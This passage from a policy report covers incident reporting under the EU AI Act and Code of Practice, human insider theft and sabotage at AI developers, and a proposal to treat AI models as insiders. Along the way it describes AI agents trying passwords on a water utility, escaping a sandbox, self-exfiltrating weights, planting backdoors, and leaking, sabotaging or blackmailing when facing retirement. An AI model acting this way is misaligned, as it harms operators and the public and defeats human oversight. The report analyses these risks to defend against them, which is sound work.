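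In the amended text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organization that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a water utility learns on 1 May that its treatment software has made residents seriously ill, and tells the provider on 20 May. If the deadline runs from when the utility learned, the provider's 15 days ended on 16 May, four days before it heard about the incident. Providers will therefore want contracts that require customers to report incidents to them promptly.

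### Causation and "irreversible" disruption

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The word "indirectly" matters because AI models often cause harm through people who act on their output. In the water utility, a model might wrongly summarize a chlorine reading as too low, and residents might fall ill after an employee adds more chlorine. The summary would have indirectly led to the harm even though the model didn't control any equipment.

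Under the Code, a developer must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even without proof. Article 73 similarly requires a report as soon as the provider finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. This standard is much easier to apply in the first days after an incident than California's test of whether a model used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk.

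The threshold for critical infrastructure is harder to apply because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the Act defines neither word. If an AI agent switches off a town's pumps for a day, the disruption may be serious, but staff can reverse it by switching them back on. If the agent runs the pumps until they burn out, lawyers could argue that the disruption is reversible, because new pumps will restore the supply in a few weeks, or that it is irreversible, because the old system cannot recover without new equipment.

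The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 has a more developed test for environmental harm. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, companies should consider the baseline condition and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. The same factors would be useful for power and water systems. Reversibility should be a matter of degree there, because a literal reading of "irreversible" would exclude nearly every blackout, regardless of how many people it affected.

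Some reversible outages are reportable for other reasons. If an agent broke into the utility's controls, that is a cyberattack, and the developer has five days to report it. If residents become seriously ill, the developer has 15 days. But if a forecasting model's mistake leaves a city without power for six hours, with no break-in and no serious harm to anyone, the outage may fall outside the EU's definition, even though a grid operator in another country would want to know about it.

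### Initial, intermediate and final reports

The Code uses phased reporting, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents.

| Report | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Within the 2 to 15 days above | Start and end dates; harm and victims; chain of events; model involved; evidence of its role; the company's response; recommendations to the authorities |
| Intermediate | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | Updates and whatever further information is available |
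| Final | Within 60 days after resolution | All of the above, plus a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses |

The root-cause analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If a company lacks any of this information, it must record that in the report. It must also keep its documents for at least five years.

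On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for serious-incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says one would expect such a form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

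More importantly, the Code's own list omits the date the company became aware of its model's involvement. The AI Office needs that date to check whether a report is late and, as the Medicare case showed, to tell slow detection from slow disclosure. A careful company will include it in the chain of events anyway.

Developers do not have to report near misses separately, but the AI Office can still learn of them through the Model Report, a document each developer must give it to justify why a model's risks are acceptable. If a near miss seriously undermines that justification, the developer must update the report and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update. This is a slow way to learn about a near miss, because the update itself is only due within "a reasonable amount of time". In the earlier example of an agent that tries three passwords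 at a real water utility and fails, the developer would have no incident to report, but it would have good reason to reconsider its claim that the model was safe to test in that environment.

### When an employee steals weights and nobody suffers harm

Suppose the company in the earlier example of stolen weights has signed the Code. The engineer copies the weights on 1 March, and the security team discovers the theft on 8 March.

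The Code's five-day deadline covers "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the glossary defines as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. An engineer who was allowed to use the weights but not to take them should count as an unauthorized actor, although the drafting could be clearer. In that case, the initial report is due on 13 March. If the company sends it that day, the next report is due by 10 April.

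The company probably cannot get the weights back, but the incident can still count as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the remaining risks. If it completes those measures on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. The thief could still have the model then, so the AI Office would be wrong to take "resolved" to mean that the danger is over.

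A developer could argue that it does not have to report a model theft that has harmed nobody. The Code gives priority to terms defined in the Act, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or a breach of fundamental-rights duties. Such a theft is arguably not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline would not apply. The Code also refers to a breach that the "involvement" of a model led to, and that wording fits poorly when the model itself was stolen.

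There is a good case that signatories to the Code must report stolen model weights before anyone uses them. The Code expressly names exfiltration by an unauthorized actor, and signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Waiting until someone uses the weights would defeat that purpose. The safest fix would be for the Commission to confirm in guidance that theft of weights is reportable even without further harm. A developer that has not signed the Code has more room to argue that it need not report, since it is bound only by the Act's wording.

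### Measures against insiders and self-copying models

The Code covers preventing such thefts as well as reporting them. Each developer must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist, including insiders. The glossary lists AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies, and also includes accidental leaks.

The measures aimed specifically at insiders are fairly basic. Developers must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access. They must also train staff to recognize and report insider threats, and must check training data for signs of tampering. Developers are supposed to use "periodic personnel integrity testing" to find out whether the measures work, but the Code does not explain what this testing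 involves.

More general security rules would probably do more to stop the engineer. A developer must keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt stored weights, and limit how many people have direct access to them. At least every six months, it must review who has access. It also needs alerts for any attempt to copy weights to a device it does not manage. With a working alert, the security team would have known about the portable drive on 1 March, perhaps while the engineer was still in the building.

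A sandbox is the main measure against a model that tries to copy itself out. The agents in the July attack showed that a sandbox can fail when other services remain reachable from inside it. The copying alerts and the limits on how fast data can leave an interface would therefore matter too, because they work whether a person or a model is doing the copying.

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. That exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

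### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents. Meta refused to sign, so it has to meet Article 55 in some other way and is not committed to the two-day and five-day deadlines.

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 in the first year. Its powers to request information, access models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than any of the three US states could impose for one violation.

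The Hugging Face breach happened just before these powers began. OpenAI had good reason to report it to the AI Office, because its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol took part and cyberattacks fall under the Code's five-day deadline. The Code also covers versions of a model with its safeguards removed. But OpenAI could have made the same argument about the Act's definition as the company with the stolen weights.

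The rules are harder to apply to OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but the Code applies to a model's entire lifecycle, including development. If GPT-5.6 Sol had not been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty under the Act to report anything to the AI Office. This gap is serious because the agents with the fewest safeguards are often in tests of this kind.

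No public record appears to show that OpenAI or any other developer has filed a serious-incident report under Article 55, or that the Commission has penalized anyone for failing to do so. Outsiders can infer little from this, since both the reports and the Commission's requests for information can remain confidential.

### Burden, overlap and secrecy

Companies complain about the work of reporting, and act legal accepts that the duty may feel like another item on a long list and will require new processes and changes in company culture. But it says the same work can help a company spot risks earlier. A simpler answer to the complaint is that the Code was meant for very few companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers, all at the frontier. The detail in a report also depends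 on how severe the incident is, and a company can combine several similar incidents in one report.

The complaint could become stronger over time. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced ones. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A reporting duty for hundreds of models would be expensive for companies, and of little use if nobody at the AI Office had time to read the reports.

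Mandatory reports would also give the AI Office a better count of incidents across companies than press coverage does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rising count of incidents in the press may reflect greater danger, wider use or more media attention. For self-driving cars, the paper checks press reports against the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars, and against the state's records of miles driven. Reports to the AI Office would not include an equivalent of miles driven, so to measure risk the Commission would also need figures on how much people use each model.

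Article 73 partly solves the problem of overlap with other EU laws. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has an equivalent reporting duty under EU law, the AI Act only requires it to report breaches of fundamental-rights duties. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of finance, where companies already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Discrimination against loan applicants by a bank's AI system would require an additional report under the AI Act, but an outage caused by the system would not.

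This exemption saves paperwork, but the authority responsible for AI may not learn that a model caused the outage unless the financial supervisor passes that information on. Article 55 has no comparable exemption, so a developer hit by a cyberattack may have to report to the AI Office as well as under other laws, such as the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. It would help if the authorities agreed on a shared form with extra questions for each law.

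Secrecy is the most persuasive of the three objections. The Act protects trade secrets in the reports, and the Code does not require developers to publish them. But confidentiality encourages candid reports. The Code's signatories also recognize that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

But confidentiality does not justify leaving victims uninformed, because notifying them directly would reveal few trade secrets. Neither Article 73 nor the Code's reporting rules require a developer to tell the people or organizations its model has harmed. A developer that reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office within five days would have complied even if it had never contacted Hugging Face. The AI Office could also publish anonymized yearly totals, as the US states will, so the public could at least tell whether anyone was filing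 reports.

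## Theft and sabotage by employees, and how insider-threat programmes work

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are to train staff, limit access to model weights and watch for copying. Google already had training, access limits and monitoring when Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, began copying confidential documents about its AI supercomputers in May 2022. The company discovered most of the copying 19 months later. Because the case went to trial, outsiders can follow it almost day by day.

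### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding wrote software that helps graphics chips run AI work efficiently, so Google gave him access to confidential designs for its data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Someone with these files could learn a lot about building the machines that train frontier models, but the charges do not mention model weights.

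Later accounts give different totals. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at the trial. The jury had to rule on 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google ran a data-loss prevention system, software that logs certain transfers and looks for confidential material leaving the network. Such systems often recognize a file by its label or digital fingerprint, and a new PDF made from pasted notes may have neither. The slow pace may also have helped him avoid detection, since 1,000 files over 346 days is about three a day.

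| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Began uploading files | Nothing |
| June 2022 | Received emails about an offer to be chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | Nothing; he never disclosed the link |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan | Nothing |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
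| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Detected this upload by 8 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything | Did not know about the earlier uploads |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Received his resignation |
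| 29 December 2023 | – | Learned of the Beijing pitch, cut his access, searched his history and found the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | – | The FBI searched his home, a day before his flight |

Google also had a system that compared badge scans with network logins and warned the security team if the same person seemed to be in two places. On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his US office while he was in China. If he logged in from a Chinese IP address on those days, the system should have raised an alert, but the indictment does not mention one.

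The investigator therefore spoke to Ding, or at least took his signed statement, on a day when his badge record was false. Google did not search his older network activity until three weeks later. In the meantime, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, so it came after he signed the statement.

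These mistakes looked less serious in early December, because people often copy some of their own work to a personal account and most of them are not starting a rival company. But checking this employee's upload history would have taken little work and would have shown immediately that his statement was false.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents properly. They told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice and that patents had already made some of the information public. Prosecutors had said access was restricted to people whose jobs related to the subject, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 160,000. The jury still convicted Ding, but trade-secret law requires only that a company take reasonable measures to keep its secrets, and a company can do so and still have poor security.

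### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) records that District Judge Vince Chhabria refused a new trial in June. He left the question of espionage for later.

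On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after the thefts in the charges had ended.

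The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and said a sentence without prison would not reflect how serious it was.

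A developer can't rely much on prison sentences like Ding's. He was sentenced 32 months after Google found the uploads, and a year in prison may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune from a start-up. Prison also can't undo a leak once other people have read the documents, although Ding's lawyers maintained that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

### The ByteDance intern and sabotage

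ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. According to the company, the interference affected a research project but not its commercial products or large language models. Chinese media later reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

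Much of what circulated about the case is unconfirmed. Social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 graphics chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. Other posts described how he had supposedly planted code in shared model files. The company had an interest in playing down the damage, and the posters had no obvious way of measuring it. Even the central accusation comes from an employer in a dispute with a former intern, so it deserves less weight than the verdict against Ding.

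Sabotage needs different defences from theft, because an alarm on outgoing data will not detect an insider who changes something but takes nothing. Training runs also often fail without any sabotage, so if someone secretly changes a run's settings to make the model learn badly, the team will probably spend the first week looking for an ordinary bug.

A more patient saboteur would leave the model working and hide a backdoor in it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a multi-year effort by the US intelligence agencies' research arm to find such backdoors. In one example, an attacker poisons the training data of a model that detects network intrusions, so that it ignores any traffic containing a hidden trigger. An employee who did this to a water utility's intrusion-detection model could let an accomplice into the network months later.

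The researchers found two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis searches the model's weights for statistical anomalies. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour, which is more effective but takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues regard the traditional methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved.

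Researchers have found that models can develop weaknesses like those a saboteur would plant, without anyone intending it, when they learn a false shortcut from their training data. An investigator who finds a strange trigger in a model may therefore be unable to tell whether an employee put it there. To guard against sabotage, it makes sense to focus mostly on controlling who can change the training data and code, and on recording every change.

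### How a programme works

An engineer might join a frontier developer with no bad intentions and decide three years later to sell a copy of its best model. An insider-threat programme gives the company several chances to stop her, the first of them before she has considered the theft.

The company vets her by confirming her identity, previous jobs and outside business interests and, with her consent, checking for a criminal record. She passes, because she has done nothing wrong. Ding would probably have passed too, since Google hired him in 2019 and the contact with Rongshu began in 2022. Vetting is more useful if the company repeats it when an employee gains access to something sensitive and at intervals after that, as nuclear plants do. Google's employment contract prohibited conflicting outside work, but Ding didn't mention his. A search for his name among start-up founders might have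 shown that he was pitching to investors in public.

Under a least-access policy, an engineer should be able to use only what her current task requires, and her permission should end when the task does. She may run experiments on a model every day without needing a copy of its weights, so the company can let her send inputs and read outputs while the weights stay in secure storage. This protects the company even if it has misjudged her, but it is unpopular because researchers lose time whenever they have to request access.

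**Two-person approval** should apply to a few actions, including copying weights out of secure storage, changing the data or code of an important training run, granting somebody new access and switching off a log. An engineer who wants to misuse one of these then has to deceive or recruit a colleague. The approver must have time to read the request and know enough to question it, and someone who approves fifty requests a day will probably approve a malicious one. Colleagues also tend to be helpful, as the employee who scanned Ding's badge was when he asked.

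A logging system records who opened, copied or changed what, and stores the records where engineers can't edit them. How long the company keeps them matters because it may not discover a theft until months later. Ding's main series of uploads ended almost eight months before Google looked for it. If Google had deleted its logs after six months, its search on 29 December would have missed the whole series.

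Employees notice things that software does not, such as a colleague asking odd questions about another team's storage or starting a company on the side. They may not report it, to protect themselves or the career of someone who could be innocent. The employee who had Ding's badge, an intern according to Mint, told Google about the arrangement after investigators asked. A company that wants people like this to come forward earlier should say plainly that it won't punish anyone who reports having done an improper favour.

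A joint review group combines what separate departments know about an employee. The security team can see an engineer's downloads, the personnel department knows that she has just resigned, and the lawyers know which of her messages the company may read. Each fact means little alone. In Ding's case, security knew by 8 December that he had uploaded confidential files and that he had assured an investigator he wasn't leaving. His manager received his resignation on 26 December. Anyone who knew about both the uploads and the resignation should have reopened the case that day. A review group also makes it harder for one suspicious manager to start an investigation alone.

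A company should save the evidence before it confronts anyone. Google asked Ding to search his own devices and delete what he found, which left him in charge of the evidence. It would have been safer to search his upload history and suspend his access to sensitive files for a few days before asking him for an explanation, and then to check his answers. This would do little harm to an innocent employee if the company kept the investigation confidential and restored access promptly.

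When an engineer resigns, the company should immediately cut their access to sensitive systems, collect their equipment and review what they have copied. Many companies check the last one or three months. A three-month review of Ding's activity would have found the December upload but missed the other thousand or so files, so anyone who has already triggered an alert should have their activity checked much further back.

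### RAND's security levels and what developers claim

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, is the best-known attempt to define how much protection is enough. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers skilled professionals who take whatever is easy. Level 3 adds insiders and criminal gangs. Level 4 covers the routine operations of the world's most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies when a theft is among their top priorities.

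Insiders remain a threat above level 3, because a state can bribe or threaten an employee or send someone to apply for a job. RAND therefore recommended an insider-threat programme together with measures that limit what any employee can do, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and tightly controlling how the weights are used. The 2024 report set no legal standard, but developers have since used its scale.

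Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels when it recommends protection for more dangerous models. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its then most capable model, including two-person authorization for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It openly excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard for that model was meant to stop, but a customer who read only the list of controls might have assumed they were covered.

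Claims like these are mostly about model weights. Ding stole designs for chips and data centres, so a developer could protect its weights at level 3 and still lose designs like those. The companies also make these claims about themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society thought should be done first. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the earlier RAND report, contributed to it. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work was among the priorities but outside the top ten. The ranking calls for some caution because several of the paper's writers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security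 services. Still, because malicious insiders are so rare, it is easy to defend favouring hardware that nobody can copy from over better guesses about people.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom five intend to steal or sabotage something. It buys monitoring software that flags 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the software flags 4.5 of the five malicious insiders and about 50 of the other 4,995 staff, so about eleven in every twelve people it flags are innocent.

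| Change to the example | Malicious staff flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Software catches every malicious insider | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| A second, independent check must agree | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Only one member of staff is malicious | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

Better detection hardly helps, because there are so many innocent people to flag by mistake. A second, equally accurate check would help a great deal if it were independent of the first, but in practice it rarely is. An employee who works at night and copies many files to meet a deadline will look suspicious to both. The figures also cover only a single round of checks. If the software made new mistakes every month, it would flag innocent people 600 times a year.

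A developer can also reduce the number of people it has to monitor closely. If only 200 employees can access the weights and two of the five malicious employees are among them, monitoring that group produces on average 1.8 correct flags and about two false ones, few enough for an investigator to look into each properly. The other three malicious employees remain, but they can't reach the weights by themselves. This is another reason to limit access before buying more monitoring.

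After a first flag, the odds are eleven to one that the person is innocent, so it would be unfair to dismiss them, tell their colleagues or report them to the police. But ignoring the flag would be foolish, because the flagged group contains nearly all the people the company is looking for. The company should quickly and discreetly check facts that would distinguish the innocent from the guilty, such as where the files went.

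### Vetting foreign staff

Many people in government and some in the industry want tighter checks on foreign employees, especially Chinese nationals. They argue that an authoritarian state can pressure a person's family at home, and that Chinese law requires citizens to support the country's intelligence work, so an employee who does not want to spy might be unable to refuse. China also runs talent programmes that reward people for bringing back knowledge from abroad, and Ding applied to one in Shanghai.

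Opponents of the policy point out that US developers depend heavily on foreign researchers. In a 2022 count by MacroPolo, a think tank, people who took their first degree in China made up over a third of the top AI researchers at US institutions. Opponents argue that driving them away would weaken the developers and might send their skills to the competitors that the policy is meant to hold back. They also cite the Justice Department's China Initiative, which the department ended in 2022 after several failed prosecutions and complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

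Nationality is also a weak signal on its own. If 1,500 of the same 5,000 staff came from countries the government worries about, and each was three times as likely as other employees to be malicious, just under three of the five malicious insiders would belong to this group on average. The threefold ratio is an assumption, and no public data supports any particular figure. Excluding the whole group would remove about 1,497 honest employees and still leave two malicious ones in the company.

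US law generally prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin. It also prohibits them from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Export rules can give employers a reason to restrict foreign nationals' access, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But those rules exempt permanent residents, and Ding became one in 2021, before his first upload.

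A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is now part of this dispute. Memoranda direct federal agencies but do not by themselves bind private employers, so the effect on a developer depends on the regulations and contract terms that agencies write. Terms that name particular kinds of access would be much easier for a company to apply fairly than a general instruction to be careful with foreigners.

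Ding's case partly supports both sides. He had links to China and lied about them, but the judge found no proof that he was stealing for its government, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes what remains as a serious but ordinary theft case. The useful warning signs were an undisclosed second job, a false badge record and uploads to a personal account, which would have been just as alarming in an engineer with no links to China. A developer that applies the same demanding checks to everyone with access to weights would catch such behaviour with less harm to innocent people, though it would still need the government's help to recognize someone whom a foreign state is threatening.

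### Whistleblowers and leakers

A whistleblower can look like a thief because both may copy documents they don't need for their work, contact outsiders and have a grievance against the company. Software that searches for these signs will flag both, and a manager who doesn't want to hear a whistleblower's complaint can then use the flag to justify investigating the person who made it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security, and that HR had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI later dismissed him for an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless planning document with outside researchers. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and even a justified dismissal looks like revenge when the people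 who received the complaint also decide what counts as a leak.

The law separates trade-secret theft from protected disclosure mainly by who receives the information and why. Ding was convicted under a federal trade-secrets statute. The same chapter of US law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A good motive alone doesn't extend that immunity to someone who publishes the secret.

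California's SB 53 adds protection for frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell whoever made a report what they are doing about it.

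Suppose an engineer learns that her company hid an agent's three failed attempts to log in to a real water utility. If she sends the relevant logs to the Attorney General, she has a good claim to protection, although the company might argue that the attempts posed no catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not cover her if she sent the logs to a newspaper, and it may not cover her at all if she works on advertising or for a contractor. If she takes a copy of the model, even to prove her point, she has stolen the weights. It is harder to say whether she would be protected if she copied 500 pages because she didn't yet know which ten mattered. She would be much safer if she first described the documents to a lawyer or the Attorney General and let them request copies.

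A company can make it harder to misuse an insider-threat programme against employees who complain. Nobody named in a complaint should be able to open or direct an investigation of the person who made it. The monitoring system should log searches of employees' records as carefully as it logs access to model weights, so that a manager can't secretly read a critic's messages. If someone who has made a protected report later triggers an alert, an outside lawyer or a board member should approve any search beyond the first basic check. That check should still go ahead, because otherwise a thief could avoid it by filing a complaint.

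### When a suspicion should become a report

No general US law requires a company to tell the police that an employee has stolen from it. Most state AI laws do not require developers to report a theft of model weights that has harmed nobody, while the EU's code probably does. Developers will therefore often have to decide for themselves whether to report a theft, and they have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk of accusing an innocent person.

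OpenAI faced a similar decision after an outside intrusion. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the FBI has far better means than a company to rule out a foreign government's involvement.

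The decision to report is easier if the company separates what happened from who did it. It may know within an hour that somebody copied the weights to an unknown device, but need weeks to establish which of three people did it. The first report can describe the copying and leave out the names. This protects innocent employees and lets the authorities start watching for the model. Similarly, if a developer has good reason to think that someone tampered with a model that utilities use, it should warn the utilities before it knows whether this was sabotage or a mistake, because they may want to switch the model off in the meantime.

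Naming a person requires more evidence. An alert from monitoring software is far from enough, given the odds above. A breach of company rules may not be enough either. One of Ding's lawyers told the jury "You can be a bad employee", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), and that is not a crime. A fair threshold would be a fact that the employee's explanation can't account for, confirmed by a second source.

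On 8 December 2023, Google knew of one upload by Ding and had a plausible explanation for it, which did not justify calling the FBI but did justify checking the explanation that day. By 29 December, Google knew about his hidden start-up, the false badge scans and more than 1,000 files, and any reasonable threshold for reporting him had long been passed. The FBI searched his home eight days later. Google did not know that he had a ticket to travel the next morning, so another weekend of internal discussion might have been too long. A developer can guard against such a delay by referring any suspicion about weights or a training run that is still open after 72 hours to a named executive, who must either report it or write down why not.

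## The proposal to treat AI systems as insiders

Linwei Ding could copy Google's designs because his job gave him access to them. An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a frontier developer needs much of the same access, but CISA's definition of an insider covers only people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo Apollo Research published in June, argues that governments should treat AI models as insiders too. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has some stake in the extra testing the memo recommends.

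### From the official definition to the model

Pistillo and colleagues start from the US National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition of insider threat. Like CISA's definition, it covers both unwitting and deliberate harm, but it concerns harm to national security. The memo reduces it to two elements: the insider has authorized access to something valuable, and does something that can damage national security. Because the definition does not require intent, it can be applied to a model without settling whether models can have intentions.

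Current deployments provide evidence that AI systems have insider-like access. The Department of War runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with highly sensitive unclassified data. The NSA reportedly uses models to search for exploitable flaws. A model used this way could learn where critical infrastructure is vulnerable.

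Most of the evidence of harmful behaviour comes from experiments with misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. The memo matches each behaviour to a category in existing insider rules.

| Behaviour of the model | Equivalent for a human insider |
|---|---|
| Secretly passes information to outsiders, or blackmails someone with it | Leak |
| Tampers with a task or a system | Sabotage or a cyber threat |
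| Copies its own weights elsewhere | Unauthorized disclosure, a cyber threat or theft of government property |
| Exposes data by mistake | Spill, an accidental disclosure |

Most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes based on them may not cover AI models. The EU's Code of Practice already lists models as possible insider threats.

Pistillo and colleagues propose adapting three measures used to vet and monitor people. Testers would try to provoke a model into misusing its access, in conditions that resemble its actual use. Monitors would watch it continuously and block harmful actions. Further controls would limit the damage if testing and monitoring failed. Agencies would decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, withdraw its access when that behaviour appears, and hold a formal review. They would assess the model when they bought it and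 for as long as they used it.

The memo overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not behave in use as they do in adversarial tests, so nobody knows how the two risks compare in size. The damage might be identical, since a power company loses its control software whether a person or a model deletes it, but preventing the damage would require different methods in each case.

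### What personnel security can contribute

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) draw on the practice of vetting and supervising staff. Paul Martin used to head the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". Their definition is narrower than CISA's because access alone does not make someone an insider.

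The proposal compares human and AI insiders by whether the harm is deliberate, whether an outsider directs it, how well hidden it is, when the tendency to cause harm began, and how much access and skill the insider has. A model might already be harmful when a company acquires it, if a hostile state arranged the acquisition much as it might send a spy to apply for a job. A sound model might also become harmful later because of new data, altered instructions or outside interference.

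Vetting needs more adaptation because a model has no identity papers or former employers, but test results and the developer's published description can serve as a rough CV. Checking its training data is a little like asking about a candidate's associates. A public body could keep a record of wrongdoing by AI systems. Martin and Mercer also warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original model, which is a particular problem for a developer that changes its internal models every few days.

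Most measures that apply after an organization grants access, including access limits, monitoring and investigation, carry over easily to AI systems. Martin and Mercer also predicted that a model was unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner was about to retire it, since they thought current models were not self-aware. Anthropic's tests of nearly the same situation later in 2025 cast doubt on that prediction.

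### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

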